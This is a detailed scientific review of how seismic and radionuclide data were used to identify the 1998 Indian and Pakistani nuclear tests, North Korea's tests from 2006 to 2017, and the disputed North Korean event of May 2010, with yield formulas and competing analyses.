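Seismologists could not confirm the number of explosions. Devices fired together at nearly the same spot produce one signal, so the recordings of 11 May show only that if there were three explosions, they happened within a fraction of a second. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that Barker and colleagues had found that India detonated three weapons, not five, but the figure of three still depends on India's account. A seismic network in Kyrgyzstan recorded Pakistan's five tests of 28 May as a single event, according to UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*.

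The yield estimates for Pakistan are less certain than they look. A formula that gives 12 kilotons for India's magnitude of 5.2 gives only about 2 kilotons for Pakistan's 4.6, not 10. To get 10 kilotons from 4.6, the rock under Pakistan would have to transmit P waves even less well than the rock under Nevada. The 10-kiloton figure may have come from the Kyrgyz network's larger magnitude of 4.8, which the Nevada formula converts to 10 kilotons. Pakistan's announced 40 to 45 kilotons is too high on any of these assumptions, but by how much is uncertain.

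### The missing signal of 13 May

The nearest open station to Pokhran was at Nilore in Pakistan, about 740 kilometres away. It belonged to the GSN, and its recordings appeared on the internet in near real time. On 11 May the P wave from the Indian explosion was 600 times stronger there than the background noise. An explosion that produced a wave 600 times weaker would have been level with the noise, and its magnitude would have been

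5.2 − log₁₀(600) = 2.4

Van der Vink and colleagues concluded that the Nilore station should have detected any seismic event at the test site above about magnitude 2.5. It recorded no signal at the time India gave for its 13 May tests.

Kvaerna and colleagues at NORSAR did the calculation more formally in *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (1998). They used the 11 May explosion to calibrate eleven stations for the Pokhran site. For each moment on 13 May, they computed the largest event there that noise at those stations could have hidden, with 90 per cent confidence. The limit was mb 2.4 at 06:51 GMT, the announced time, or mb 2.9 using only distant stations, without Nilore.

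These limits are far below the detection threshold. An event at Pokhran would have had to reach about mb 3.5 for at least three of the eleven stations to detect it. Adding Nilore hardly changed that figure, because it depends on the third-best station. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) call the lower limit a monitoring threshold, meaning the largest event that could have happened unnoticed. An explosion of magnitude 3 at Pokhran might never have entered a bulletin, but anyone who downloaded Nilore's waveform data would have seen it.

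With the slope for small explosions, a magnitude of 2.4 corresponds to 9 tons using the constants for eastern Kazakhstan and 22 tons using the Indian scientists' constant for Pokhran. Published limits from the Nilore recording vary more widely. Wallace's was 10 to 20 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*, and Barker and colleagues allowed 30 to 300 tons. India had announced 800 tons, which by the Indian formula should have produced a magnitude of about 4.0 in firm rock and a signal at Nilore about 40 times larger than the magnitude 2.4 limit.

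Sikka and colleagues answered that Barker and colleagues had scaled down from too low a yield for 11 May. They wrote that scaling from 60 kilotons would put the smallest explosion detectable at Nilore at 0.1 to 1 kiloton, close to what India had announced. Their own scaling rule does not produce a range that high. Going from magnitude 5.2 to 2.5 reduces 60 kilotons to 15–25 tons, or to about 120 tons with the slope for small explosions.

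In later press releases, India gave a better explanation, that the devices had exploded in a sand dune. Loose, dry ground can weaken the signal tenfold or more, which would raise the limit from 22 tons to a few hundred. That is still below the 800 tons India claimed, but no longer far below. Without data from Nilore, the same allowance for loose ground would have raised the limit to about 700 tons, and India's claim would have been hard to challenge. Even at Nilore, a device yielding only a few tons would not have produced a visible signal.

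Open stations can stop sending data when it is most needed, as happened with Pakistan's own tests. The feed from Nilore, a station that the University of California, San Diego, ran in cooperation with a Pakistani nuclear centre, stopped two hours before the first explosion on 28 May. Stations in other countries still recorded the tests.

### India's defence of its largest test

The Indian scientists put the combined yield of the 11 May tests at about 58 kilotons. They first argued that the magnitude of 5.2 was too low because the two main explosions were a kilometre apart from east to west, so their P waves reached stations to the east or west at slightly different times and partly cancelled each other. Their correction for this raised the magnitude to 5.39.

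The delay is easy to estimate. At the distances of the stations that Kvaerna and colleagues used, a shift of one kilometre in the source changes the arrival time by at most about 0.07 seconds. If two equal waves of period *T* arrive a time τ apart, their combined amplitude falls to

cos(πτ / T)

of what it would be if they arrived together. For waves with a period of one second this is 0.97, a loss of about 0.01 magnitude units. Even at half a second the loss is only 0.05 units, and it is smaller still when one explosion is much larger than the other, as India said. Douglas and colleagues (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, also found the assumption unjustified. They were British government seismologists and published in the Indian journal *Current Science*.

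The second Indian argument was a comparison with India's only earlier test, at the same site in May 1974. Comparing magnitudes at stations that recorded both events removes most effects of the path, so the ratio of the two yields is more reliable than either yield alone. Sikka and colleagues listed eight such stations. With their interference correction, the magnitudes differed by 0.5 on average and the yields by a factor of 4.45. Without it the average difference is 0.425 and the factor about 3.6. Douglas and colleagues used twelve stations and obtained a factor of about 3 at most. Van der Vink and colleagues, from an array in Canada, put it near 2. The yield for 11 May then depends on both this ratio and the yield of the 1974 test:

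| Yield ratio, 1998 to 1974 | If 1974 was 13 kt | If 1974 was 8 kt | If 1974 was 5 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 (Sikka and colleagues) | 58 kt | 36 kt | 22 kt |
| 3.6 (same stations, no correction) | 47 kt | 29 kt | 18 kt |
| 3.1 (Douglas and colleagues, maximum) | 40 kt | 25 kt | 16 kt |
| 2 (van der Vink and colleagues) | 26 kt | 16 kt | 10 kt |

The Indian figure is supported only by combining the largest ratio with the largest estimate of the 1974 yield. India first announced 12 kilotons for the 1974 test, and Sikka and colleagues defend 12 to 13 kilotons with calculations of how the rock fractured. However, one Indian estimate is 8 kilotons, and the seismic magnitude suggests about 5.

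Wallace also tried to estimate the 1974 yield from the size of the crater, and the Indian criticism of this method is persuasive. Sikka and colleagues point out that Wallace used a rule for how deep a device must be buried to contain its radioactive gases, which does not predict whether a crater will form. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons history, adds that the crater method gives a yield of a kiloton or less, well below Wallace's seismic estimate.

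India's scientists also objected to treating Pokhran like the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, citing the American error over Soviet yields. Their objection is sound in principle, but they derived their alternative constant by fitting the formula to the 1974 test. That test's yield is uncertain, so the constant is too. Earthquake recordings indicate that the region transmits seismic waves well. Sikka later said, in Frontline's *Spectral defence*, that the 1974 device had been in sandstone and shale and the 1998 thermonuclear device in granite. If so, the 1998 explosion would have made a stronger signal for its yield, and calibrating against the 1974 test would overstate that yield.

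The Indian team also obtained 58 kilotons from surface waves, using an average Ms of 3.62. Douglas and colleagues considered the American surface-wave magnitude unreliable and obtained 15 to 20 kilotons. In *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (the date in the title should be 11 May), Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005) reported that the surface waves at Nilore were upside down, as if the ground had collapsed inward. They concluded that the explosion had released stress already stored in the rock, equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 4.0, and that the surface waves from this release had overwhelmed the explosion's own. This is a reason for caution about any yield estimated from the surface waves. The P/S ratio at 6 to 8 cycles a second still identified the event as an explosion.

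Douglas and colleagues judged the yield to be closer to 20 kilotons than to 60, and the evidence supports them. A yield of 20 kilotons means that the thermonuclear device did not produce the 43 kilotons India claimed for it. The yield alone does not show that the device failed, because seismograms do not reveal a weapon's design, and Sikka and colleagues note that other countries have tested thermonuclear devices of only a few kilotons.

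In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparations at the test site, said that the thermonuclear yield had been much lower than claimed (Arms Control Wonk, *India's H Bomb Revisited*, 2009). He cited the seismic measurements, so his statement adds little independent evidence. He also wanted India to stay out of the test-ban treaty and test again. India's official position has not changed. *The May 1998 Pokhran tests* (Chidambaram, 2008) gives the thermonuclear device a yield of 45 kilotons and calls all five tests fully successful. India's scientists had instruments close to the explosions and correctly say that measurements made there are more accurate than distant ones, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

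### Identifying North Korea's first test

North Korea's test of 9 October 2006 was so small that the US Geological Survey's automatic system missed it. Herrmann, Walter and Pasyanos (2007) recount in *Seismic Source and Path Calibration in the Korean Peninsula* that analysts found the P waves once they knew where to look. According to Kim and Richards (2007), in *North Korean nuclear test*, the agency then used 31 stations to place the explosion about 40 kilometres northwest of the city of Kilju, near Mount Mantap, where satellite images had shown tunnelling since the late 1990s.

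Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, of Columbia University, had a much closer recording, from the open station at Mudanjiang in northeast China, 370 kilometres north of the test site. Much of China's seismic data is closed to foreigners, but China operates this station with the USGS and the American university consortium, and its readings reach researchers almost immediately. Kim and Richards posted the seismograms on a public web page that same month, under the title *Presumed Underground Nuclear Explosion on 9 October 2006 in North Korea*.

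Mudanjiang had been recording for years, so Kim and Richards could compare the 2006 event with earthquakes and known chemical explosions from the same part of Korea, whose waves had crossed much the same rock. The event began with a sharp, strong P wave and had weak S waves, like the chemical explosions and unlike the earthquakes. In *Seismic signature* (2007), they argued that the detail available about such a small test answered claims that nobody could monitor a test ban.

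This comparison has held up for the later tests. In *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, Walter, Dodge and colleagues (2018) measured P/S ratios at frequencies of 2 to 4 cycles a second at Mudanjiang, an open station with a good archive. The ratios clearly separated all six declared tests from the region's earthquakes. The older comparison of body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes, which the treaty's data centre uses for routine screening, had trouble distinguishing the same explosions from earthquakes.

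Kim said the seismogram of the second test, in May 2009, was almost "a carbon copy" of the first test's. The amplitudes were three to seven times larger at stations that recorded both tests, so Kim and Richards concluded that the yield was about five times larger. Kim estimated it at 2.2 to 4 kilotons, while Russia's Defence Ministry said 15 to 20. *Latest Korean Blast Outdid 2006 Nuke Test* (2009), in Columbia University's State of the Planet, notes that some other estimates used distant stations or lacked the 2006 recordings as a baseline.

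### Locating the tests inside the mountain

A location calculated for one event at a time can be off by ten kilometres or more, mainly because the model of the Earth is imperfect. Two explosions at the same site share almost the same path to each station, and therefore almost the same error. Relative location uses this. If the second explosion is displaced from the first by a vector Δx, the difference between their arrival times at station *i* is

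Δtᵢ = Δt₀ − pᵢ (Δx · uᵢ)

where Δt₀ is the time between the explosions, uᵢ is the direction towards the station and pᵢ is the time the wave takes to cover one kilometre horizontally. The error in the model has dropped out. Stations in several directions then determine Δx and Δt₀ together.

For a wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second, moving the explosion 100 metres towards a station advances the arrival by about 0.012 seconds. Nobody can time the start of a faint wave that precisely by eye, but cross-correlation can measure the difference. Schaff, Kim and Richards, in *Background Seismicity for parts of the northern Korean peninsula*, describe the shift from using first arrivals to using tens of seconds of waveform. According to 38 North's *Response to So Gu Kim Regarding Geo-Positioning of North Korea's Past Nuclear Tests* (2017), such refinements have reduced location errors from tens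 of kilometres to a few hundred metres.

Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019), in *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, list coordinates from one of these studies. They put the 2009 test about 2.2 kilometres west-northwest of the 2006 test, and all five tests after 2006 within about 0.8 kilometres of each other beneath Mount Mantap. These locations fit the tunnels visible from space. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Next Nuclear Test* (2022), North Korea used the site's East Portal only for the 2006 test, apparently abandoned it because of contamination, and conducted the next five tests from the North Portal.

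Relative location shows where the explosions were in relation to one another, but not where they were on the map. The study behind these coordinates located the January 2016 test using satellite radar measurements of how the mountainside moved during the explosion. It then used the relative locations to work out the positions of the other tests.

### Depth and yield

The magnitudes and the published estimates for the six tests, from Voytan and colleagues, are as follows:

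| Date | mb (USGS) | mb (CTBTO) | Published yields | Published depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.5–2 kt | 200–600 m |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1–10.5 kt | 300–710 m |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.5–32.5 kt | 320–700 m |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2–24.4 kt | 420–783 m |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3–115 kt | 476–800 m |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 30–300 kt | 450–800 m |

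The tests took place in tunnels under a mountain, so the depth depends on where in the mountain each tunnel ended. Rock at greater depth is under more pressure, and an explosion there opens a smaller cavity and sends out weaker waves. A large explosion far down can therefore look like a smaller one nearer the surface. Pasyanos (2021), in *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment*, uses a model in which the yield *W* is

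W = M₀ z^0.44 / k

Here M₀ is the seismic moment, a measure of source strength calculated from long-period waves, *z* is the depth and *k* depends on the rock. For the 2006 test, Herrmann and colleagues report a moment of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ newton-metres from the open stations at Mudanjiang and at Inchon in South Korea. With the model's values for granite, this gives 0.9 kilotons at a depth of 200 metres and 1.5 kilotons at 600 metres. A separate study by Murphy and colleagues at the company SAIC, which used the ratio between the 2006 and 2009 signals, also found 0.9 kilotons at 200 metres for 2006, according to Arms Control Wonk's *DPRK Nuclear Tests* (2011). The SAIC study's best fit for 2009 was 4.6 kilotons at 550 metres.

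Depth also affects the body-wave magnitude. For an explosion 700 metres down in granite, the depth phase, which reflects off the surface, arrives only about a quarter of a second after the direct P wave. The two overlap, and the measured amplitude depends on how they combine. Voytan and colleagues reduced this effect by measuring only the first cycle of the wave at high frequencies. They also used the shape of the mountain to constrain the depth. The ridge of Mount Mantap is about 800 metres above the tunnel entrance, and they assumed that the tunnels slope upward at about 4 per cent for drainage.

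The depth range for the 2017 test changes the estimated yield by a factor of only 1.3 in Pasyanos's model, a small part of a tenfold spread. Disagreements about the measurements matter more. Two teams' seismic moments for the six tests differ on average by slightly more than a factor of two. The USGS magnitudes are all 0.2 higher than the CTBTO's, and with the formula for eastern Kazakhstan, that difference alone raises the estimated yield of the 2017 test from about 160 kilotons to 290.

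The choice of stations can also distort comparisons between tests. Only 18 recordings of the 2006 test met the quality standard of Voytan and colleagues, compared with 517 for 2017. All 18 came from Warramunga in Australia, where the rock beneath absorbs little energy and signals are unusually strong. A simple average of the recordings made the 2017 waves appear 9 times larger than those of 2006, but comparing the two tests only at sensors that recorded both gave a factor of 35.

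With that correction, Voytan and colleagues estimated about 1.4 kilotons for the first test and 250 for the last, while their separate modelling of wave amplitudes gave 2.6 and 230. Chaves, Lay and Voytan (2018), in *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, had given the 230-kiloton estimate an uncertainty of 50 kilotons. These figures depend on assumptions about the type of rock and the rate of absorption, so the margin does not cover every possible error. The 2017 test was certainly by far the largest of the six. North Korea said it was a hydrogen bomb, but the seismograms cannot establish whether it was.

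### The collapse of September 2017

Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, stations recorded a second event of about magnitude 4 at the same place, which could have been a smaller test. Walter and colleagues found that its P/S ratio at Mudanjiang resembled an earthquake's, which was evidence against an explosion, but its waves contained much less high-frequency energy than those of earthquakes or explosions. A collapse in Nevada had shown the same deficit. It occurred about 20 minutes after the 138-kiloton Atrisco test of 1982, when the roof of the cavity gave way and left a crater 359 metres wide.

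A full moment tensor describes a collapse more directly. Unlike the routine solution for the Semnan earthquake, it can register a change in volume. This change, or isotropic part, is the average of the three outward-force terms:

M_iso = (Mxx + Myy + Mzz) / 3

It is positive for an explosion. A horizontal crack that closes under the weight of the rock above has three negative terms in the proportions −1, −1 and −3, where −3 is the vertical term.

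Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, calculated full tensors for all six tests, the 2017 collapse and five earthquakes in the region. A positive volume change made up at least 50 per cent of the tensor for every test. For the collapse, 54 per cent was a negative volume change, and most of the rest was also consistent with a closing crack. The earthquakes were mainly shear, so the three types of event formed separate groups. Pasyanos cites an earlier set of solutions in which the isotropic part, which represents volume change, was 72 to 85 per cent for the six tests. Both sets of solutions show a positive volume change for the tests, but the percentage evidently depends on the method.

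The result for the collapse is less certain than it appears from those numbers. Analysts shift the computed waves slightly in time to allow for errors in the Earth model. When Ogden and colleagues used the same shifts for the collapse as for the explosion, the solution became mostly shear, though the fit was poor. When they kept the best shifts but used higher frequencies, the volume change turned positive, as in an explosion, and the fit was not unreasonable. A collapse remains by far the most likely explanation, because the low-frequency solution fits best and agrees with the high-frequency evidence. But an outsider who ran the software only once, with unsuitable settings, could have announced a second nuclear test.

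Smaller seismic events followed for months. Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018), in *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, found at least thirteen, including the collapse, and thought the others might be aftershocks. Walter and colleagues preferred to call them probable earthquakes. They were 4 to 8 kilometres north of the site, and a cross-correlation search found related events from 2014 and perhaps 2011, before the large explosion. Both groups agree that none of these events was another nuclear test.

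### Public stations and the treaty's network

Public data were enough to identify the 2006 explosion and estimate its yield. Voytan and colleagues took all their recordings from the IRIS archive, which had more than 2,500 stations for the 2017 test. Open and treaty data overlap, however. Voytan and colleagues' measurements for 2006 came from Warramunga, an array in the treaty's network whose recordings are also public. Ogden and colleagues combined treaty stations with open ones and with arrays that an American university had run along the southern edge of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, so a reader with only open data could repeat much of their work but not all. SAIC's *Advanced Analysis of the North Korean Nuclear Tests* also used both open and treaty data.

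The treaty's network was quick and sensitive. Auer and Prior report that 22 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's 2006 test, 59 detected the 2009 test and 94 detected the 2013 test. In 2013, member states had a first location and magnitude in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. For India's test of 13 May 1998, which produced no detected seismic signal, the upper limit on magnitude would have been mb 2.9 if the Nilore station had been out of service. That limit came from the treaty's distant stations, most of them arrays.

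Some useful recordings were in neither system. In 2007 South Korea still had not released data from about 20 broadband stations and 80 to 100 accelerometers on North Korea's first test. The Air Force Technical Applications Center keeps its findings secret, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Drums in the Deep*.

Evidence that the explosions were nuclear came from radioactive gas. In 2006 a treaty station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon-133 consistent with a leak from the Korean peninsula, and a mobile detector in South Korea also found xenon. Seven to eight weeks after the 2013 test, treaty stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon isotopes in proportions that matched the date of the explosion. No other organisation detected radioactivity from that test. Nobody detected any from the 2009 test, so outsiders had to rely on North Korea's announcement, a seismogram nearly identical to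 that of 2006, and Richards's judgement that secretly assembling several kilotons of conventional explosive was implausible.

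## The disputed North Korean event of 12 May 2010

In May 2010, air-sampling stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive material that nuclear fission had produced only days earlier. North Korea had announced no test, and no seismologist had reported an explosion there that month. In 2015 two seismologists identified a tiny event near the North Korean test site and concluded that it was a nuclear explosion of about 3 tons. Others have concluded that it was probably an earthquake. The dispute is unresolved, partly because all known seismograms of the event come from northeast China, and outsiders could obtain only some of them.

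### Fission products in the air

Lars-Erik De Geer, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, was the first to argue publicly for a test. He recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* that experts who saw the Russian and Japanese readings could not explain them. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) reported that four stations had detected xenon or its decay products between 13 and 23 May, each time in air that had crossed North Korea a few days before. The highest xenon reading was only 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre, which means that one atom in each cubic metre of air decayed about every 100 seconds.

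On 13 May, a South Korean government station at Geojin, 10 kilometres from the border, made the first detection when it found xenon-133 and xenon-135. The fission must have been recent, because xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours and less than half a per cent of it remains after three days. From 15 May, the treaty's station on Okinawa detected barium-140 and lanthanum-140, and its station at Ussuriysk in Russia detected lanthanum-140. The treaty's station at Takasaki in Japan also detected xenon, but nearby nuclear plants often release some.

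Barium-140 comes from xenon-140, a gas that lasts only seconds to minutes. The stations detected only xenon and products of its decay, which is what an underground explosion would release if it leaked gas almost immediately.

Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the ratio of the two works as a clock. If a sample starts as pure barium, the ratio of the two activities after *t* days is

R(t) = 1.15 × (1 − e^(−0.358 t))

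using half-lives of 12.75 and 1.68 days. The ratio is 0.76 after three days and 0.96 after five, and then levels off near 1.15. The Okinawa readings indicated that the fission had occurred on 10 or 11 May, most probably around 06:00 GMT on the 11th. A later refinement moved the most probable time to about 17:00.

De Geer at first proposed two tests, in April and May, of 50 to 200 tons each, because the mixture of xenon isotopes at Geojin did not seem to fit a single explosion. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) showed that a single explosion could explain the mixture if the xenon had separated early from the iodine that continues to produce it. Wright also used models of air movements to trace the material back and found that the North Korean test site was its most likely origin. However, the models did not predict a plume reaching Ussuriysk at the right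 time.

Access to radionuclide readings was also patchy. South Korea did not publish the next 12-hour sample from Geojin, which would have helped to date the release. Later calculations suggest that the plume also passed over Beijing, but the treaty's station there was out of order for the first half of 2010.

### What the open station could rule out

Seismologists could test the claim because De Geer had named dates. Schaff and colleagues searched recordings from 14–16 April and 10–11 May 2010 at Mudanjiang, the open station in northeast China about 370 kilometres from the test site. They cross-correlated these with templates from the station's recordings of North Korea's declared tests and found no explosion. Richards (2015) noted in a presentation that most of the detections were spikes from human activity near the station.

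Schaff and colleagues concluded that no explosion above about one ton and in firm contact with the rock had taken place near the test site on those days. This was strong evidence against ordinary underground tests of 50 to 200 tons, but weaker evidence against decoupled ones. With the decoupling factor of about 70 from the American Sterling test, a 50-ton explosion would look like a 0.7-ton one and could have escaped the search.

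The search also did not cover the event that was later disputed. It occurred at 00:08:45 GMT on 12 May, about nine minutes after the period examined by Schaff and colleagues.

### Zhang and Wen's detection

Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen found the event in recordings from several stations in China's Jilin province, roughly 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site. They reported it in *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test on 12 May 2010* (2015).

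Their method, "match and locate", searches for an event and its location at the same time. An analyst lays a grid of possible locations over the region. For each grid point *x*, the analyst calculates how much earlier or later the waves would arrive at each station than they did from the template event, shifts the correlation traces accordingly and averages them:

M(x, t) = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ(t + τᵢ(x))

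Here Cᵢ is the correlation on channel *i*, τᵢ(x) is the shift for that grid point and *N* is the number of channels. A weak match at one station could be noise, but matches at many stations reinforce one another when the assumed location is right. The highest average put the event about 900 metres south and 200 metres west of the 2009 nuclear test. Zhang and Wen's *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test* estimates the location error with a simulated small test, made by shrinking the signals of the 2013 test about 15,000-fold and adding the background noise of May 2010.

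Zhang and Wen measured a magnitude of 1.44 from Lg waves, which travel through the continental crust, making the signals about 300 times weaker than those of North Korea's first test. Using records from SMT, a borehole station about 120 kilometres from the test site, they compared the event's ratios of P waves to S waves with those of two nuclear tests and three earthquakes. They classified the event as a nuclear explosion and estimated its yield at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8.

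The yield came from a formula for Novaya Zemlya with a correction for depth:

m = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y) − 0.7875 log₁₀(h / 120Y^(1/3))

where *Y* is in kilotons and *h*, the depth, is in metres. Zhang and Wen took *h* to be 230 metres, from the difference in height between a presumed tunnel entrance and the ground above the event. A magnitude of 1.44 then gives about 2.8 tons. At a depth of 100 metres the same magnitude gives 1.5 tons, and at 50 metres 0.85 tons. The depth was a guess, and the first two terms come from explosions of at least a kiloton, so the stated error of 0.8 tons is much too small. Kim, Richards and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, point out that the depth correction was also meant for P waves and not for Lg. If the event was an explosion, they estimate its yield at around one ton, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor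 of five.

Even if the event was an explosion of a few tons, the seismograms could not show that it was nuclear. In 1998, seismologists set off four chemical explosions of one or two tons in northeast China for a research project, and the Mudanjiang station recorded all of them.

### Looking for the event in other recordings

The recordings that Zhang and Wen used were not available to other researchers. Richards complained about this at the CTBTO's science conference in June 2015, in *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea*, but also reported finding some confirming evidence. He later co-wrote the main argument that the event was an earthquake.

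Once other researchers had the exact time, they could search for the event in archived data. *Open Seismic Data Supporting the Occurrence of an Event* (2015) describes an intensive search of the public IRIS archive, which held recordings from the NECESS Array, a temporary network of 127 stations that operated in northeast China from September 2009 to August 2011. Several stations had recorded the event faintly, but only the nearest, NE3C, about 160 kilometres from the test site, gave a signal good enough for measuring P/S ratios.

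Bill Walter and Sean Ford of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found the signal at NE3C. In *International Monitoring System Correlation Detection at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2015), they measured the smallest event that a suitable template could detect at Mudanjiang and at the nearest treaty arrays, which are at Ussuriysk and at Wonju in South Korea. They found that an explosion with the location and magnitude that Zhang and Wen gave should have been detectable at all three stations, but none showed it.

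The missing detections are evidence against Zhang and Wen's exact account, but not against the event itself. Cross-correlation loses sensitivity quickly with distance from the template event, so it could have missed a source a few kilometres away or at a different depth. It could also have missed an explosion with about a third of the claimed yield. The lack of a detection at Mudanjiang is weak evidence in any case. Kim and colleagues found that waves from what seems to have been another event reached the station just when those from the 12 May event were due, and masked them.

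### The case for an earthquake

Won-Young Kim, Paul Richards, David Schaff and Karl Koch obtained better data from the Dongbei Broadband Seismographic Network, which Kin-Yip Chun, formerly of the University of Toronto, had operated just north of the North Korean border from 2004. Chun gave them the signals of the 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests and of the 12 May event.

They first checked whether the event was real. At each station they noted how close the correlation peak was to the expected arrival time, and how far they had to search before finding a higher one. At station DB08, the peak was 0.18 seconds from the expected time and the nearest higher one was 46 seconds away, so the probability of a chance match was about 0.18/46, or 0.4 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities for five stations gave about 1 in 80 billion. That probability is somewhat too low, because they counted only stations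 with a peak near the expected time. Even so, the event was almost certainly real.

Kim and colleagues located the event 4 to 10 kilometres southwest of the 2009 test, using Lg waves and, separately, the arrival times of P and S waves. Zhang and Wen had put it less than a kilometre from that test. But the Dongbei data were poor for locating the event. All the stations lay to the north, and the mismatch between predicted and observed Lg times was six times larger than in the team's study of 3,689 events in and around China.

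To classify the event, they built a formula from recordings of 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions at Mudanjiang. The explosions were three nuclear tests, the four research explosions of 1998 and five industrial blasts. For each event, they measured the logarithm of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 cycles a second. A standard statistical method then found the weights that best separated the two groups:

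D = −7.46 + 12.88r₁ + 4.28r₂ − 26.81r₃ + 40.19r₄

The four *r* values are the logarithms, in order of frequency. A positive *D* indicates an explosion and a negative one an earthquake. The earthquakes had an average logarithm of about −0.2, and *D* is −13.6 if all four values are −0.2. The explosions averaged about 0.5, which gives a *D* of 7.8. The formula classified all 24 events correctly, with an expected error rate of 1.15 per cent. Including horizontal ground motion reduced that rate to 0.57 per cent.

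Kim and colleagues then applied the formula to the Dongbei recordings, and it classified the 2006 and 2009 tests as explosions and the 12 May event as an earthquake. They also read the P/S values for SMT off a graph in Zhang and Wen's paper. With these values, the formula again classified the known earthquakes and nuclear tests correctly and the 12 May event as an earthquake. The recording from NE3C gave the same result. The disagreement was partly about method, since Zhang and Wen had compared the curves without an objective rule for telling earthquakes from explosions.

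### How firm the verdict is

No station had all the recordings needed for a direct comparison. Mudanjiang had recorded earthquakes and nuclear tests but gave no usable signal for the 12 May event. The Dongbei data included the event and two tests, but no earthquakes. The NECESS Array had recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts and the event, but it was not operating during any of the declared tests. Kim and colleagues therefore had to assume that a formula derived at one station would work at others.

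Kim and colleagues tested this assumption with mixed results. A formula based on NECESS data classified all 12 explosions at Mudanjiang correctly but misclassified about half the earthquakes as explosions. The Mudanjiang formula classified all six earthquakes in the NECESS data correctly but misclassified two of the four explosions as earthquakes, the error that would matter most here. They blamed poor recordings and doubts about what some of the events were. The error rates of about 1 per cent at Mudanjiang are nevertheless weak evidence of the reliability of the verdict on the 12 May event.

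Another difficulty is that the nuclear tests in the Dongbei data were hundreds of times stronger than the event. Kim and colleagues answered that the four research explosions of 1998 were similar in size to the event, and that all had higher P/S ratios at Mudanjiang than the event had at the Dongbei stations. Above 11 cycles a second, the event's ratios rose towards those of explosions but stayed well below those of the two tests at the same stations.

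Kim and colleagues also considered whether decoupling could have made an explosion look like an earthquake. A charge in the middle of a cavity usually produces even higher P/S ratios than one in firm contact with the rock. A charge near the cavity wall might produce stronger S waves, but these should fade at low frequencies, and the Dongbei recordings showed no such fading. They called their conclusion preliminary and wrote that they were "not stating there is rigorous evidence" for an earthquake.

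*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) uses recordings from the same Dongbei network and reaches the opposite conclusion, classifying the event as a small explosion. It places the event within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test, based on P waves it describes as highly similar to those of known tests, whereas Kim and colleagues had found no P-wave correlations good enough to use. The study used machine learning to find reference earthquakes and explosions in the recordings and checked the explosions against open satellite images. It argues that analysts should set the dividing line between earthquakes and explosions separately for each station, because P/S ratios vary with the station, the noise and the size of the event. This is a serious objection to applying a formula from Mudanjiang to Dongbei, but neither classification is secure.

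### Evidence other than seismograms

Other evidence has not settled the matter. De Geer cited a North Korean newspaper report of 12 May 2010 about successful nuclear fusion. But 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) points out that the first news of that announcement came more than seven hours before the seismic event. It also found satellite images of the test site inconclusive. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis wrote that a secret test was a reasonable hypothesis, but he was not convinced by the case for it, mainly because of its methods. De Geer replied on 38 North to correct what he regarded as misunderstandings.

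The lanthanum at Ussuriysk could have come from a reactor and been unrelated to the material on Okinawa. But adding together the Ussuriysk measurements from three days later revealed barium-140 there too, which makes a common source much more likely.

In 2019 scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources found that three stations had recorded faint infrasound signals consistent with the place and time of the seismic event. At Ussuriysk, noise produces a similar signal only once or twice a week, so a chance match there is unlikely. But a deeply buried explosion of a few tons should not produce infrasound detectable hundreds of kilometres away. The signals fit better with an explosion near the surface or one that vented gas through a tunnel.

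The radioactive traces are strong evidence of recent fission, probably in North Korea, but they do not establish that the seismic event was their source. Even if the event was an earthquake, De Geer's claim could still be true, because a sufficiently small or well-decoupled test might have left no visible seismic signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that such conflicting evidence could justify a request for an on-site inspection, but no state can demand one until the test-ban treaty enters into force.

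### Which recordings each team had

| Team | Recordings | Distance from test site | Access for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaff and colleagues | Mudanjiang | about 370 km | Open |
| Zhang and Wen | Jilin stations, including SMT | 80–200 km | Closed |
| Ford and Walter | Treaty arrays at Ussuriysk and Wonju | about 400 km | Governments, or researchers under contract |
| | Mudanjiang and the NECESS Array | about 370 km; from 160 km | Open |
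| Kim and colleagues | Mudanjiang and the NECESS Array | about 370 km; from 160 km | Open |
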